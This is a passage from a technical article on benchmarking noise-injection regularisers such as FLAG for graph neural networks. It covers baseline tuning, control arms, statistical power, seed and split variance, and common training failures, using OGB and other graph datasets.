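Kong and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 75.58% for GIN on ogbg-molhiv, a figure they took from the OGB leaderboard. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, who tuned GIN with a grid search, report 72.09%. This gap of 3.5 points is more than three times the 0.96 points that GIN gained from FLAG. Luo, Shi and Wu (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, report 78.35% for the same network. All three papers use the official split, and the first two scores differ by nearly five standard errors, so chance explains little of that gap. Most of it probably comes from settings and implementation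 details.

The differences can be far larger on Roman-Empire, a graph of the words in a Wikipedia article, with edges between words that are consecutive or linked by grammar. *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* (2024) reports 36.23% for a GCN and 62.12% for an MLP. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2024) quotes an earlier GCN score of 73.69% and reports 91.27% after its own tuning. The two papers may use different splits, but most of the increase from 73.69% to 91.27% comes from residual connections, without which the tuned GCN scores 74.84%.

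In the 2024 study, Luo and colleagues tuned the learning rate, width, depth, dropout rate, normalisation and residual connections of GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT on 18 node classification datasets. They retrained graph transformers, in which any two nodes can exchange information directly, with the same search space. The three older networks ranked first on 17 of the 18 datasets. The 2025 study did the same for whole-graph tasks and added components such as edge features and positional encodings. Its networks ranked in the top three on all 14 datasets and first on eight.

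The tuned networks allow a rough comparison with FLAG (scores in percent):

| Dataset | Network | Baseline in the FLAG paper | With FLAG | Tuned, without FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | GCN | 71.74 | 72.04 | 73.53 |
| ogbn-arxiv | GraphSAGE | 71.49 | 72.19 | 73.00 |
| ogbn-arxiv | GAT | 73.65 | 73.71 | 73.30 |
| ogbn-products | GraphSAGE | 78.70 | 79.36 | 83.89 |
| ogbn-products | GAT | 79.45 | 81.76 | 80.99 |
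| ogbn-proteins | GCN | 72.51 | 71.71 | 77.29 |
| ogbg-molhiv | GIN | 75.58 | 76.54 | 79.28 |
| ogbg-molpcba | GIN | 22.66 | 23.95 | 27.03 |

Ordinary tuning and standard components beat FLAG in six of the eight rows. Neither study added FLAG to the tuned networks, so its gains might still add to those from tuning and standard components. But most of FLAG's published gains come from networks that could have improved by several points without it, and such gains may not carry over to a stronger baseline.

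The tuned networks already train with dropout, which is a form of noise. Removing it lowers their scores by 1.5 to 1.7 points on ogbn-arxiv and 3.0 to 3.5 on ogbn-products. On ogbg-molhiv, the tuned GCN's score drops from 80.12% to 74.31%. A useful test therefore measures whether further noise helps once dropout is well tuned.

Recent comparisons of regularisers do not settle whether noise helps. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares six regularisers on seven graphs, but none of them perturbs the node features. The closest is NASA, which replaces a node's neighbours with more distant nodes. It raised a GCN's accuracy from 69.5% to 72.0% on a graph of computer products, but lowered a graph transformer's accuracy on Cora from 76.6% to 64.1%. The baselines are again in doubt, because the best regularised GCN on Cora scored 83.25%, below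 the 85.10% of the tuned GCN in the 2024 study, although the two papers split the graph differently.

### A protocol in six steps

1. Before looking at any test score, fix the metric, the data splits, the smallest gain worth detecting and the number of runs.
2. Tune the network without noise, with as many trial configurations as the noisy network will get.
3. Match the training time as well as the number of epochs.
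4. Train separate arms with no noise, with random noise of equal size, with the auxiliary target but no noise, and with the full method.
5. Choose the noise scale on validation data, and include zero among the candidates.
6. Retrain the chosen configurations with fresh seeds, and report every run.

Noise adds settings to tune, so the baseline should get as many trials as the noisy network. If the search for the noisy network covers 12 ordinary configurations at five noise scales, the baseline should get 60 ordinary configurations. Wang and colleagues keep the learning rate, dropout rate and other settings identical with and without their regulariser, but the comparison is still uneven because only the regularised network gets an extra setting tuned on validation data.

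A method that gets more tuning trials can score higher without being better. If all configurations are equally good and validation scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best of five trials will be about 1.4 points above the true average, and the best of 50 about 2.7. The fresh seeds in step 6 remove this luck, but a wider search can also find better configurations, so the search budgets still have to match.

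Tuning every variant equally can require many training runs. *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?* (2026) tests whether GNNs that learn a transformation for each edge benefit from that learning. For one network, it compared eight variants, including controls, using the same four learning rates on ten splits of each of five datasets. That search alone took 1,600 runs.

*A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) tunes each arm once on a split made with seed 42, then tests it on splits made with seeds 1 to 10. This saves compute, but it leaks test data into tuning when all the splits come from the same graph. With 60% of the nodes used for training and 20% for validation, a test node in a later split has an 80% chance of having influenced the choice of settings. Ngo and colleagues avoid this by tuning separately within each split.

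Researchers can match the training time by shortening the noisy run, as Kong and colleagues did for FLAG. Training the baseline for longer is a useful second check, since it shows how much the extra hours would help without noise. If the longer run overfits, researchers can use the validation score to select an earlier epoch, so the extra time does no harm. This check can change the conclusion. In the experiments of Perez and colleagues on OMol25, doubling the ordinary training improved force prediction as much as denoising pre-training did.

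For clean accuracy, the validation data in step 5 should be clean. For robustness, they should contain the expected corruption. For simulators, the score should be the error over a whole rollout. Validation data can still favour too little noise if they resemble the training data more than the test data do, as in ogbn-products. The remedy is to use the training data to build a validation set with a larger shift. Test scores should never be used to choose the noise level.

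### What each control arm isolates

A random-noise control for FLAG should use noise of the same typical size (root mean square) as FLAG's measured perturbations in each pass. It should also keep the three passes, so that the training time matches. Comparing $M = 1$ with $M = 3$ is a weaker test because it changes the size of the noise along with its direction. Setting $M = 1$ leaves only the uniform starting noise, whose typical size is 0.58 times the step size $\alpha$. With $M = 3$, the perturbation in the third pass has a typical size of 1.5$\alpha$ if the gradient signs vary at random and 2.1$\alpha$ if they agree.

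| Method | Noise without the rest of the method | The rest without noise |
|---|---|---|
| FLAG | Random noise of equal size in each pass | Does not exist, as FLAG has no extra target |
| Noisy Nodes with relaxed positions | Same noise, denoising weight zero | Predict the displacement from the clean start |
| Noisy Nodes with the clean input as target | Same noise, denoising weight zero | Uninformative, as the input already contains the answer |
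| ICON | Random node features, no penalty | Penalty between two runs without identifiers |

The last cell, ICON's penalty without identifiers, is worth testing if the network uses dropout. Two forward passes on the same graph then differ in their dropout masks, so the penalty could still regularise the network. If this version does as well as the full method, the identifiers contributed nothing.

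Running all four arms shows whether the effect of the noise depends on the target. Suppose the scores are 70.0 with neither, 70.2 with noise alone, 71.0 with the target alone and 72.0 with both. Noise then adds 0.2 points without the target and 1.0 with it, so 0.8 points come from the combination. On QM9, noise alone did almost nothing, but no arm tested the target alone, because the target was the clean input. Estimating the effect of the combination takes twice as many runs per arm as estimating a difference of the same size between two arms, because it includes the random error of four averages instead of two.

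### How many runs

Let $s$ be the standard deviation between runs and $d$ the smallest gain worth detecting. For a two-sided test at 5% significance with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size $d$, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is typical of ogbg-molhiv, a gain of 0.5 points requires 15.7 × 1.44/0.25, or about 90 runs per arm. A gain of 1 point requires about 23. Halving the gain always quadruples the number of runs.

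The number of runs needed varies greatly between datasets. On ogbn-arxiv, where the standard deviation is 0.2, ten runs per arm are enough to detect a 0.25-point gain. On ogbl-ddi, where it is around 5, detecting even a 1-point gain would take nearly 400 runs per arm.

Ten runs per arm, the usual number on OGB, can reliably detect only gains of 1.5 points or more if the standard deviation is 1.2. If the true gain is 0.5, such an experiment has about a 15% chance of a significant result. To be significant, the measured gain must also exceed 1.05 points, so every success would overstate the true gain at least twofold. Small published gains on noisy datasets are therefore likely to shrink when someone repeats the experiment, even if the method works. (FLAG's standard errors, worked out earlier, measure the uncertainty of a result after the fact. The calculation here is for planning one.)

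The standard deviation comes from a pilot experiment, and a small pilot gives a poor estimate of it. After ten runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and after three, anywhere from half to more than six times. Adding runs until the difference becomes significant is also a mistake, because each extra look at the results is another chance of a false positive.

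Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Both arms use the same split and seed in each pair, and the test uses only the differences between their scores. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 45 pairs give the same statistical power as 90 unpaired runs per arm. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmarking tool built around paired tests, resets every random number generator before each combination of task, model and seed. This is not quite enough for noise injection, because drawing the noise uses up random numbers, and the dropout masks and batches in the two arms soon stop matching. Using a separate generator for the noise keeps them the same.

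An average gain can hide large differences between splits. *Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe* (2026) compares its classifier with a baseline on ten splits of a graph of photography products. The average gain is 0.39 points, but results on individual splits range from a loss of 3.89 to a gain of 3.64, and the classifier beats the baseline on only six. Publishing every score lets readers see this variation and run a paired test themselves. The published scores should include runs that diverged, because leaving them out favours whichever method fails more often.

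The same paper tests the average gain on each of its six datasets, rather than treating the 60 differences from ten splits of each dataset as independent. All six gains are positive. If the noise had no effect, the chance of all six having the same sign would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. With five datasets it would be 6.3%, so a claim that a method helps "in general" needs at least six datasets to pass this test at the 5% level.

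### What repeated seeds do not measure

A new seed usually changes the initial weights, the order of the batches and the noise, but not the test data or the chosen settings. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that data sampling, initial weights and the choice of settings all markedly affect results. Error bars from seeds alone are therefore too narrow for a claim about new data.

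*Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) measures two of these sources on five graphs (standard deviations in points):

| Dataset | Between seeds, same split | Between splits, same seed |
|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Minesweeper | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Tolokers | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Questions | 0.47 | 1.00 |

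The second column also contains some training noise, since changing the training data changes how a network trains even with the same seed. For Questions, subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.88 points due to the split. Fifteen runs on a single split would give the average score a standard error of 0.89, almost all of it from the split. Three seeds on each of five splits, the design of Ngo and colleagues, would give 0.41, and one seed on each of 15 splits would give 0.26. When new splits are available, it is better to use a different one for each run. Pairing the arms removes the part of this error that affects both equally.

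Official OGB scores must use its fixed splits, but researchers can make extra splits by the same rule, for instance with a different cut-off year or set of molecular frameworks, and report those results separately. Random splits would be easier to make, but they remove the difference between training and test data.

A finite test set also limits precision. If exactly one of two networks is correct on 6% of 1,000 test nodes, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, even if the nodes are independent. The problem is worst for small molecular datasets. In *Repurposing Unified Topological Signatures for Graph Representation Learning* (2026), each test fold of MUTAG holds about 19 molecules, so one molecule changes accuracy by about 5 points. Several comparisons on MUTAG stayed inconclusive after 90 evaluations, although the same comparisons were significant after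 50 on two larger datasets. Those 90 evaluations also reuse the same 190 or so molecules, so they provide less information than 90 independent tests.

### Signs of trouble

| Sign | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The training loss never falls | Too much noise, or labels that no longer fit the noisy inputs | Measure the loss on clean training data, then cut the noise tenfold |
| The gain vanishes once dropout is tuned | The noise only made up for too little regularisation | Tune dropout and noise together |
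| Clean accuracy is poor although the noisy training data fit well | Batch-norm statistics that describe noisy inputs | Recompute them on clean data |
| The denoising loss falls while the main loss stalls | The denoising loss dominates the updates | Compare the two gradients and lower the denoising weight |
| Predictions change with the random draw | Noise still on at test time, or reliance on particular random values | Predict twice from the same input |

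Training loss normally stays somewhat higher with noise because it now includes the noise penalty. A long plateau at the start can also be normal, as with random node features on EXP. The loss on clean training data is a better guide. If that is also stuck, the network is not learning from the features.

During training, batch normalisation rescales each hidden value by its mean and variance over the current batch. At test time, it uses running averages of these statistics from training. Suppose a hidden value has a variance of 1 on clean data and noise raises this to 1.5. The network divides clean test values by $\sqrt{1.5}$, which reduces their standard deviation to 0.82, while the later layers were trained on values with a standard deviation of 1. All three FLAG passes use perturbed features, so the running averages never include clean data.

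Kong and colleagues tested keeping separate batch normalisation statistics for clean and perturbed inputs on ogbn-arxiv. Accuracy rose from 72.04% to 72.11% for GCN and from 72.19% to 72.21% for GraphSAGE, and both gains are well within chance. The shift was evidently harmless at their small step sizes, but larger noise could make it matter. A check that takes less compute is to run clean training data through the finished network and update only the running averages. Batch normalisation itself added 0.65 points for GCN and 1.91 for GraphSAGE, more than FLAG added to either, so a baseline without it would be poor.

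Comparing the lengths of the two losses' gradients in the shared layers shows whether a denoising loss is dominating the main one. The loss values are a poor guide because they have different units. Changing the weight of the added loss during training can help, but whether to raise or lower it depends on the loss. Wang and colleagues phase their regulariser in gradually because it relies on the network's own predictions, which are unreliable at first. That reason does not apply to denoising, whose targets are correct from the start, and *Equiformer* starts with a high weight and lowers it.

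With plain noise, FLAG or Noisy Nodes, two predictions from the same clean input should be identical. If they differ, the noise or dropout is probably still on. If they agree but accuracy is higher with noise than without, the network may have learned to use the noise to tell nodes apart. With random node features, an invariance ratio well below 1 is a reason to average predictions over several draws or add a penalty such as ICON's. The number of draws per prediction should be reported with the score.
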